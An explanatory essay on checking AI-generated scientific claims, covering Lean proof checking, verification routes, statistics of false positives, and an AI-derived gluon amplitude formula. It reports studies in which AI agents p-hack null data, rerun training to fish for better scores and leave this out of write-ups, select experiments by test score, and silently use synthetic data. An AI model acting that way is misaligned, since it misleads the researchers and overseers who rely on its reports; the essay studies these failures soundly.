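# Verifying AI scientific claims in fields that lack formal proof checkers

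## What a proof checker does and what other sciences lack

Researchers have several verification routes, or ways to find out whether a scientific claim is true, including repeating the experiment, reanalyzing the data and asking specialists to read the paper. Mathematicians can also use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Most claims in physics, biology and economics can't be checked this way. This matters more now that AI systems make scientific claims in large numbers. Some of these systems, known as AI scientists, carry out several stages of research themselves, from hypothesis to write-up. If an AI scientist proves a theorem in formal language, a computer can check the proof, but if it reports that a drug works or that a policy created jobs, people have to use other verification routes, which are slower, less certain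 or both.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user first writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's formal language, and then the proof. On paper, the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number takes one line, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean the user also has to define "even", and every equals sign needs a definition or a rule of arithmetic to justify it. Few people write all of this out by hand. They use tactics, small programs that fill in the missing steps and assemble a complete record of the derivation. A separate program, the kernel, has the sole job of checking that record. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, as Lean's reference manual points out, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces.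 For the same reason, the kernel can check a proof from a student, a crank or an AI without relying on trust in its author.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reran the proof on university servers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*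 that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors. None of these people had to understand the argument first, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain it.

Mathematicians have already adjusted their habits to proof checkers. In December 2026 OpenAI published two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spheres, is false. Only one came with a Lean proof. The other builds on tools that Kim Morrison helped invent, yet Morrison still wrote of it, "so maybe it is nonsense!" (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

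The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, one let through a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which an outside checker also passed. Developers fixed the bug an hour after the report (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Lean's developers responded to the bug by adding and improving checkers. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Some people also worry that an AI might look for kernel bugs to exploit instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had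 not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The risk from kernel bugs remains, but it looks smaller than the risk that the formal statement doesn't express the theorem people wanted.

### What the verdict leaves open

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement", according to the Lean manual. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project that teaches mathematicians Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

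That slip is fairly harmless, since no one can prove a false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove does more damage. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning there is a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point y. Swapping the order of the quantifiers turns this into the statement that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. The kernel would accept a proof of that statement because it is trivially true (take x = y), even though it has nothing to do with the theorem.

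Such mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Sometimes the statement alone is too long to read comfortably. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the guide's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

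A proof checker also doesn't check the written argument that accompanies a formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in prose. This mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem if its formal statement is right, but the prose, which is what people learn from, can contain mistakes that the Lean check did not cover.

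In mathematics, people still have to judge whether a formal statement expresses what they intend, but a proof assistant leaves them less to check. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to check only a short statement, which number theorists had vetted beforehand, and no one had to read the 17 million lines of proof.

### What a claim about the world contains

Most sciences cannot shrink the task of checking a claim in this way. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives a basic reason, which is that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to derive results from. Quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other. Outside some specific problems in physics, a kernel has nothing to check a claim against. Even agreed axioms would not be enough, because a fact about what happened in a laboratory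 or a labour market does not follow from axioms.

Suppose an AI scientist studies a city that gave free bus passes to 10,000 young adults. It reports that employment among them rose by four percentage points, or 400 people (a measurement); that the passes caused the rise (an inference); that free passes would do the same in other cities (a generalisation); and that no one has shown this before (a claim to novelty). Each can be wrong even if the others are right. The payroll records may count people twice. A large warehouse that opened that year may have done the hiring. The passes may have worked only because this city has unusually good buses. An economist may have published the same finding in 1994.

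The evidence offered for a true claim can also be flawed. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed the gravitational redshift, an effect that Einstein's general relativity predicts. Cornelio and colleagues recount that his measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, and that critics used the episode against Einstein for decades until later experiments corrected the error.

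### The verification routes

Each route examines a different part of the bus-pass claim.

A *consistency check* tests whether a claim contradicts itself or what people already know. If only 300 of the pass holders were out of work at the start, the number with jobs cannot have risen by 400. The check takes little effort, but many false claims pass it.

In an *experiment*, researchers intervene in the world and measure the result. The city could hand out passes by lottery and compare winners with losers. Because the warehouse would hire from both groups alike, a difference between them would suggest that the passes had an effect.

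*Reproduction* means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether the numbers match. It catches coding errors and made-up figures, but it would return the same four points, with any effect of the warehouse still included. In a *robustness check*, an analyst keeps the original data but makes other reasonable choices, such as leaving out the districts near the warehouse, to see whether the finding holds. *Replication* tests the same claim on new data, perhaps from a second city with free passes. Writers often use these terms loosely, and a paper that "replicates" may only have had its code rerun.

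An *expert panel* is a group of specialists who judge a claim by reading and reasoning, without new data. A labour economist who knows the city may remember the warehouse. In an *adversarial review*, a person or an AI has the task of finding what is wrong with the claim. *Debate* is a form of adversarial review in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a less capable judge.

Debate comes from research on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods by which people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or fully judge themselves. The bus-pass claim hardly needs these methods, but a claim whose reasoning no economist could follow would need them.

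### Ranking the checks

Some checks deserve more trust than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI scientists, sorts the available checks into eight tiers by two criteria. The first is soundness, or whether a claim that passes must be true. The second is resistance to gaming, or whether an AI can pass without being right.

| Tier | Signal | Typical setting |
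|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier, such as a proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can run; scores for single reasoning steps | Coding |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics |
| IV | Match between a claim and its cited source | Literature reviews |
| V | Stand-in score, often from a trained model; known threats to a test's validity | Systems that improve against a metric |
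| VI | Judgement of a human expert | People working with AI |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents; activity logs | Teams of AI agents |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | AI as judge |

They place most current research agents in the lower part of the table.

The two ends of the order are hard to dispute. At one end, if a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, and persuasive wording cannot affect the result. At the other, a language model that grades answers agrees only roughly with human graders, and it favours long answers, answers in certain positions and its own output.

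The middle of the ranking is less convincing. Placing Tier II above Tier III makes sense for software, where running the program tests the claim directly, but less sense for claims about nature. Ding and colleagues put rerunning published analyses in Tier II, above physical experiments, but rerunning the bus-pass analysis would not detect the warehouse, whereas a lottery would. However, they also call laboratory platforms the strongest grounding available to a research agent. Tier III also groups instruments with simulators, though a simulator can only work out the consequences of the equations it was given.

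The survey ranks human experts at Tier VI, below citation matching at Tier IV. Its two criteria, resistance to gaming and soundness, are supposed to rise together, but here they conflict. The order is defensible on resistance to gaming, because a program that matches claims to sources is harder to sway than a professor. It may well be backwards on soundness, because a correctly cited source can still fail to support the conclusion, as the survey concedes, and a good professor might notice this.

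The survey is also inconsistent about some placements. It puts models trained to verify answers in Tier V in the main discussion and in Tier II in an appendix. It ranks a specialist model's confidence in its own prediction among the weakest signals in one place and in Tier III in another. Replication on new data has no tier of its own. The survey justifies the order by reasoning from the two criteria and doesn't measure how often claims that pass each tier turn out to be true. The table is best read as a sensible first guess that is firm only at the top and bottom.

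Despite these objections, the survey is right that its tiers grade checks rather than systems, and that a single paper usually contains claims at several tiers. When an AI runs a telescope, observation provides a solid test of where it chose to point, because the object is either there or not, but nothing in the process tests the AI's interpretation of the spectrum. In an automated laboratory, the instrument confirms that a sample has some property, but not that the AI has explained the cause correctly, that the result holds outside the range of conditions tried, or that it is new. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-tested part of a paper tends to make the rest seem more credible.

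### Cheap hypotheses, slow tests

All of this matters more when claims arrive faster than people can test them, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July essay based on interviews with the company's own researchers, argues that they now do. It says AI agents have made hypotheses abundant and fairly cheap, while refutations "remain physical and institutional — and so, costly and slow". The essay treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can do the checking there, but holds that the gap between proposing and testing is widening in most other disciplines. *AI for Science*, from the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, starts from the same premise.

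In one of the essay's cases, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had taken nearly ten years to find out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. Before they published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the team's finding that the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés could recognise this answer as right only because his laboratory had already done the work. Otherwise, he would have had five plausible explanations and would have had to start testing them to choose between them.

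Automated laboratories will help somewhat. Google DeepMind is investing in them but admits that they suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. Automation also doesn't make cell cultures grow faster.

The best reply to the argument is that AI may produce better hypotheses as well as more of them. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed a benefit, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. If that held generally, laboratories would need fewer tests per discovery, and the bottleneck would ease. But five drugs are far too few to tell, and the agent's developer picked the example. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 tests a year. With 40 hypotheses it can test half of them, and with 4,000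 it can test one in 200. Its discoveries then depend on how well a person or program chose the 20, and the other 3,980 stay untested however convincing they look.

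## Why passing a check is weak evidence when AI produces the claims

Every test in the empirical sciences lets some false claims through, so a hypothesis that passes may still be false. How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on the test, but also on the share of tested claims that were true to begin with and the number of attempts that went into each one, both of which AI affects.

### From a pass to a probability

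The fraction of claims passing a test that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is the fraction of all tested claims that are true. The test's *power* is the fraction of true claims that pass it, and its *false positive rate* is the fraction of false claims that pass it.

Suppose AI scientists produce 10,000 claims and 5% of them are true, so 500 are true and 9,500 are false. Researchers put them all through a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, which are ordinary standards in medicine and social science. The test passes 400 true claims and 475 false ones, so 54% of the accepted claims are false. The 5% false positive rate is the share of false claims that pass the test, which is easily mistaken for the share of accepted claims that are false.

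If b is the base rate, w the power and a the false positive rate, then:

share of accepted claims that are true = bw ÷ (bw + (1 − b)a)

With the same test, the share is 14% if one claim in a hundred is true and 94% if half of them are.

Genetics had this problem before AI agents existed. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these links at least three times, and only six of those replicated consistently.

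The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had used the same reasoning in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that his argument was partly circular, because his model treated studies as such weak evidence that few could ever make a claim probable. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the credibility of findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of study. Both sides accepted that the probability of a claim depends on much more than whether its result was statistically significant.

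No one has measured the base rate of true claims among those made by AI scientists, and the 5% here is only an illustration. Better models could raise the rate, but it could also fall if testing an idea takes so little effort that researchers have less reason to drop weak ones first. Until someone measures it, a reader can't calculate how likely a claim is to be true given that it passed a test.

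### Checks that miss the same errors

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that false claims that passed the first test are no more likely than other false claims to pass the second. But suppose half of the 475 false claims that passed rely on the same payroll database, which counts some workers twice. A second analyst who uses that database will make the same mistake, and all of those claims will pass again.

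| Tests passed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| Two independent tests | 320 | 24 | 93% |
| Two tests, with half the false claims sharing a flaw that both miss | 320 | 249 | 56% |

A better second test would not help much. Even if it passed every true claim and caught every false claim unaffected by the database flaw, about 237 false claims would remain beside the 400 true ones, so only 63% of the accepted claims would be true. Ioannidis gives a general form of this limit. If R is the ratio of true to false claims and bias alone makes a fraction u of the false ones look positive, the share of accepted claims that are true cannot exceed R ÷ (R + u), however accurate the test. In the example of 10,000 claims, if bias makes 10% of the false ones look positive, the limit is 34%.

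AI systems can share errors in many ways. One model may write an analysis, rerun it and review it, with the same gaps in its knowledge each time. Separate runs can also lose their independence by accident. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports an example from a stress test of AI scientists for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Rowstron and Chadha built an agent called Albert and placed it in simulated worlds, where it had to discover invented laws of nature by experiment. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use them. Rowstron and Chadha did not consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant that several runs could agree because they had all copied one mistake. They then isolated the runs from each other.

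### One result out of many

A 5% false positive rate applies to a single analysis chosen in advance. If an analyst runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance that at least one is "significant" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose AI scientists ran 20 such analyses for each of the 10,000 claims and reported only the best one. About 6,100 false claims would pass along with nearly all 500 true ones, so only 8% of the accepted claims would be true, compared with 5% before any testing. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so 20 of them would produce a false positive less often than this, but an agent can run more than 20.

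Researchers call this *p-hacking*, after the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. A reader who knows that there were 20 analyses can correct for this simply by requiring a p-value of at most 0.0025 from each. Knowing the number of attempts can also make a finding more credible. Moonesinghe and colleagues consider a field with one true claim for every ten false ones, in which ten independent teams with 80% power study the same claim. If at least three get significant results, the claim is true with 90% probability. By the same formula, a reader who knows only that at least one team succeeded should put the probability at 20%.

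In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether AI agents report selectively. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and debt, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They gave the data to coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A valid test would have produced one about 5% of the time. Luna also reported a significant result 97% of the time on data from three published economics studies in which Gunsilius and colleagues had shuffled the treatment or made one up.

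Luna's programs were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on fresh data with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. The error came from choosing an analysis after seeing which ones gave significant results, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have found nothing wrong. Some agents did correct for running several tests, but this didn't fix the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

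To correct for this, the researchers replayed each agent from the start on many random subsamples of its data. They compared how often the agent chose the same analysis when that analysis looked at least as good as it had originally with how often it did so when the analysis looked worse. For Luna on the simulated data, the rates were about 10% and 0.3%, respectively. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes roughly 0.25. The correction reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but the corrected test missed more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance.

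The request in this experiment invited a search, and agents given a fixed question may behave better. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other. Both increases were within the margin of error. The first agent's verdicts changed more than its estimates. In one run, it loosened the significance threshold and counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. Together, the two studies suggest that letting agents choose the question does more damage than pressing them to reach a particular answer, though neither study tested that comparison directly.

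Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data, is the traditional defence against p-hacking. It works less well when an AI model makes the measurements, for instance by sorting thousands of speeches by tone. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model, look at the results and revise the plan before registering it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that the model's settings also affect the data themselves. A researcher who tries several prompts can get a false result from the model's labels alone, before making any statistical choice.

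### Why errors collect where a check is blind

Suppose an AI scientist makes 100 errors in every 1,000 claims and an automatic check catches 90 of them. If the system's developers train it by rewarding claims that pass the check, training gradually removes those 90 errors. It does not remove the other ten, because they earn as much reward as true claims. After training, the check catches none of the system's remaining errors, even though it has not changed and used to catch 90% of them.

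If an error that the check can't detect takes less work than a true result, a system trained to pass the check earns more reward per unit of effort by making the error, and training makes such errors more common. A false positive rate measured on human papers may therefore not hold for papers by a system trained against the same check. The same concern applies if AI does AI safety research.

This can happen without retraining, because choosing among a system's outputs has a similar effect. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave the systems an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could have seen the answer in training. Machine learning researchers normally set aside some data, the test set, to measure how well a finished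 method works on new cases. Neither system trained on the test set, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to write up. They favoured experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak, so the scores in the finished papers were partly luck.

ARIA's tests counted how many hidden rules an agent found in each of five simulated worlds, but did not penalize wrong ones. Each world had about five rules. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. An agent that found three rules and invented two more scored the same as one that found three and stopped. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to add a penalty. They also reported the best of three runs, so an agent able to solve a world half the time would appear to solve it in seven cases out of eight. Such a score is tolerable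 for comparing models, but developers who trained on it would be teaching agents to guess.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that an agent with one numerical goal will tend to discard unexpected results that might lead a scientist to question the goal. This prediction is based on how such agents work and still needs a direct test.

### Errors in what AI scientists do

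*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents reach their answers. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, including simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of runs, they labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or change of belief, and traced how the steps connected. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The agent made a claim that it never tested in 53% of them, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, and a run counted towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence even once.

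The 68% figure has some caveats. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on routine tasks with a known procedure. The best agents did very well on these tasks, so much of the ignored evidence was probably unimportant. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the figure was lower, at 60%, but the agents were much less reliable. When they had to identify ions or work out a molecule's structure, their chance of succeeding four times in a row was below 10%. A language model did the labelling, although it agreed with human experts on 96% of labels in a small sample. The strongest of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, is now well behind the frontier.

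Newer agents still have the problem in a different form. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered benchmark questions about biological data so that the evidence for the official answer was missing or reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the rows, left 98% of answers the same. When the evidence was missing, Claude agents noticed, but they often gave the official answer anyway and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The comparison covers only 22 tasks, but it means that a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that an agent got its answer from the data.

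*DISCERN*, a benchmark built on public life-science datasets, shows the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 203 tasks, many with a hidden trap. In one, the agent had to find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers long stretches, but the standard software looks for short ones by default. With that setting, the program runs normally and returns a result that looks complete but splits up the marked regions and underestimates their total length.

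Agents earned perfect scores in 61% of attempts at preparing data, 34% of attempts at analysing it and 0.6% of attempts at proposing hypotheses. The last figure is low partly because the marking was strict, since GPT-6 Astra averaged 73 out of 100 on the hypothesis tasks. More tellingly, in 126 of the 425 attempts where an agent fully recognised the problem with an analysis, it got only half marks for taking that problem into account in its conclusion.

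The agents also rejected good data. Huang and colleagues included some sound datasets, and agents accepted these in only 19 of 64 attempts. Astra accepted one of its eight and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. This lowers the power term in the earlier formula. If an agent like this screened research, it would reject true findings along with false ones, and the share of accepted claims that are true could fall.

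*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of whether agents could invent a useful training method for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The target was the improvement from a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's gave no improvement.

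Both agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length while barely acknowledging the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional. The test covered only one task with one target method, so it can't show how often agents do this, but two leading models of 2026 did it without anyone asking them to.

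An exaggerated write-up doesn't always fool a reader who knows the question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results outright, but few readers know a question as well as they did.

There is less evidence about invented data. Luo and colleagues found that both of their systems occasionally created synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the paper. Thomas Burger, a computational biologist interviewed in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), worries that an AI tool that cleans real measurements could strengthen or distort a signal. This would be harder to spot because there would be no separate fake dataset to find.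 Burger was describing a possibility and gave no count of cases. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have reported that it produces "hallucinated structures" in regions with no fixed shape, though users can spot these by the low confidence scores there.

### What a reader can find

Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-written research contained any of the faults they were studying, such as picking experiments by test score. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A human specialist might do better from the paper alone, but some of these faults leave no trace in it.

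The table extends this to the errors above. Most of it is inference from how each error arises.

| Error | What the paper shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no test behind it | The test is missing | The paper |
| Conclusion too strong for the results | The numbers don't fit the wording | The paper |
| Old method presented as new | Nothing, unless the reader knows the earlier work | A literature search |
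| Unsuitable software setting | The setting, if the paper lists it | The code |
| Contrary evidence ignored | Usually nothing | A log of every result the agent received |
| Best of many runs or analyses | Usually nothing | A log of all runs, or replays |
| Invented or trimmed data | Usually nothing | The code and the original data |
| Good data rejected | There may be no paper | A log of abandoned work |

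Developers seldom release what the lower half of the table requires. Ding and colleagues audited 24 working systems, most of them built for AI research, and found released code for 83% but either execution traces, which record what the system did, or random seeds, the numbers needed to repeat a run exactly, for only 38%. Checks that the findings were new were also reported for 38%, although the people who classified the systems agreed less often about this than about released files. With code alone, a reader can rerun the published analysis but can't tell whether the system ran others that were left out of the paper.

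*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that produces better logs by making an agent record each hypothesis, each test and the evidence behind every change of belief. An ordinary planning agent, run for comparison, never wrote down a belief and updated it against the evidence, so a reviewer could not have told why it reached its conclusion. However, the agent under the protocol still assigns the strength of its own beliefs, and an agent that had made up its mind beforehand could produce an equally tidy log.

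In an application about immigration and support for welfare that Gunsilius and colleagues describe, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, which might have reassured someone reading its log. But in the researchers' replays, it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Detecting this pattern takes many reruns of the same agent. Mossel (2026) points out in *The Refutability Gap* that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat a run.

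## Derivations and consistency checks in theoretical physics

A missing log matters less when an AI's result is a derivation, because a physicist can check each step without knowing how the AI found it. Theoretical physicists can also test a new formula against exact requirements before anyone runs an experiment. These checks make theoretical physics closer to mathematics than any other field in which AI systems now make claims. In February 2026, physicists from OpenAI and several universities published a formula that one AI model had proposed and another had proved.

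### The gluon formula

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate a *scattering amplitude*, a number that gives the probability of each outcome. The simplest approximation, known as tree level, leaves out quantum loops. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which depends on how it spins relative to its direction of motion. According to a standard textbook argument, the tree-level amplitude is zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) report an exception.

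The textbook argument relies on counting. An amplitude for n gluons contains n polarisation vectors, which describe the gluons' spins, and each must multiply another vector to give a number. Under a suitable convention, any two polarisation vectors multiply to zero, so each must multiply a momentum instead. Tree-level diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few. However, the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way, because the convention then requires dividing by zero.

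Physicists describe the momentum of a massless particle with two pairs of numbers. In this alignment, called half-collinear, the first pairs all line up but the second pairs do not. This can't happen in ordinary spacetime, where one pair determines the other. It requires complex momenta or Klein space, a mathematical variant of spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. No collider can produce it, but the claim is about what follows from Yang–Mills theory, the standard theory of gluons, and can be checked by calculation.

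The human authors worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand. The expression has two terms for four gluons, eight for five and 32 for six. They then considered only the case where one minus gluon decays into several plus gluons, for which GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter expressions. For four gluons, the two versions are:

by hand: ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

GPT-5.2 Pro: ¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

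Each s is +1 or −1, depending on how the momenta of two gluons lie relative to each other. The two expressions disagree for four of the 16 combinations of signs. For example, when s₁₂ and s₄₁ are +1 and the other two are −1, the first expression gives −1 and the second gives 0. Conservation of momentum rules out all four combinations in this kind of decay, so the short version is correct there. Outside this kind of decay, some of them can occur and the short version fails.

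GPT-5.2 Pro then guessed a formula for any number of gluons:

amplitude = product of ½(s₍m,m+1₎ + s₍1,2…m₎) for m = 2 to n − 1

The second sign in each bracket compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Every bracket contributes −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is also always −1, 0 or 1 once some standard factors are divided out.

A pattern that holds in four cases can fail in the next one. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but six points give 31 rather than 32. So the formula needed a proof. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of GPT-5.2 worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The published proof is ordinary mathematics written for human readers. It starts from a general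 recipe that sums one term for each way of splitting the gluons into consecutive groups. In the decay, every term vanishes except the one where each gluon is its own group, and conservation of momentum turns that term into the formula.

People chose the problem and knew where to look. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) traces the idea behind the half-collinear case to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, and describes the model's contribution as simplifying the expressions and spotting the pattern.

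### What each check would have caught

Guevara and colleagues checked their results in several ways. The most important check used the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer and is equivalent to summing all the diagrams. The table lists which errors each check could detect and which it could miss.

| Check | Requirement | Would catch | Could miss |
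|---|---|---|---|
| Cases worked by hand | The formula matches for three to six gluons | A wrong simplification | A pattern that fails at seven gluons |
| Berends–Giele recursion | The formula solves the recursion for every n | A failure at any n | A mistake in adapting the recursion to this alignment |
| Soft theorem | As one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes the one for n − 1 gluons times a known factor | A wrong factor for each added gluon | An amplitude twice too large for every n |
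| Reflection | Reversing the gluons' order flips the sign if n is odd | Some sign errors | Errors that are the same in both directions |
| U(1) decoupling and Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Certain sums over different orders of the gluons are zero | An error in one ordering | An amplitude twice too large for every n |

The last three checks compare amplitudes only with one another. If the formula were twice as large as it should be for every number of gluons, it would still pass all three. The hand calculations and the recursion would reveal the error because they determine the amplitudes' actual size. The soft theorem could also have exposed the mistake in the textbooks. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude isn't zero in this alignment, and from that the theorem implies that the four-gluon amplitude must be nonzero for some momenta.

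Guevara and colleagues reported that they had verified all the requirements by explicit calculation for the amplitudes in general, outside the decay, but they left the details for a later paper. All of the checks share some premises, including Yang–Mills theory and the standard rule for handling division by zero, although physicists have considered other rules in Klein space.

Other researchers have since supported part of the result. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) derives exactly the same four-gluon amplitude from a different calculation, in a curved spacetime. This is good evidence, although it covers only four gluons and uses the same rule for division by zero. In a technical review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, Miller (2026) also accepts that these amplitudes aren't identically zero. This is weaker evidence, because he accepts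 it in a footnote without rederiving the amplitudes, and he was writing another paper with Guevara at the time.

Miller's review also includes a formula that Zvi Bern and three colleagues proposed for a different set of gravity amplitudes, with any number of particles. Physicists have trusted it for decades, though it was still unproven as of August 2026. By that standard, the AI's gluon formula had unusually strong support from the start.

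### From gluons to gravitons

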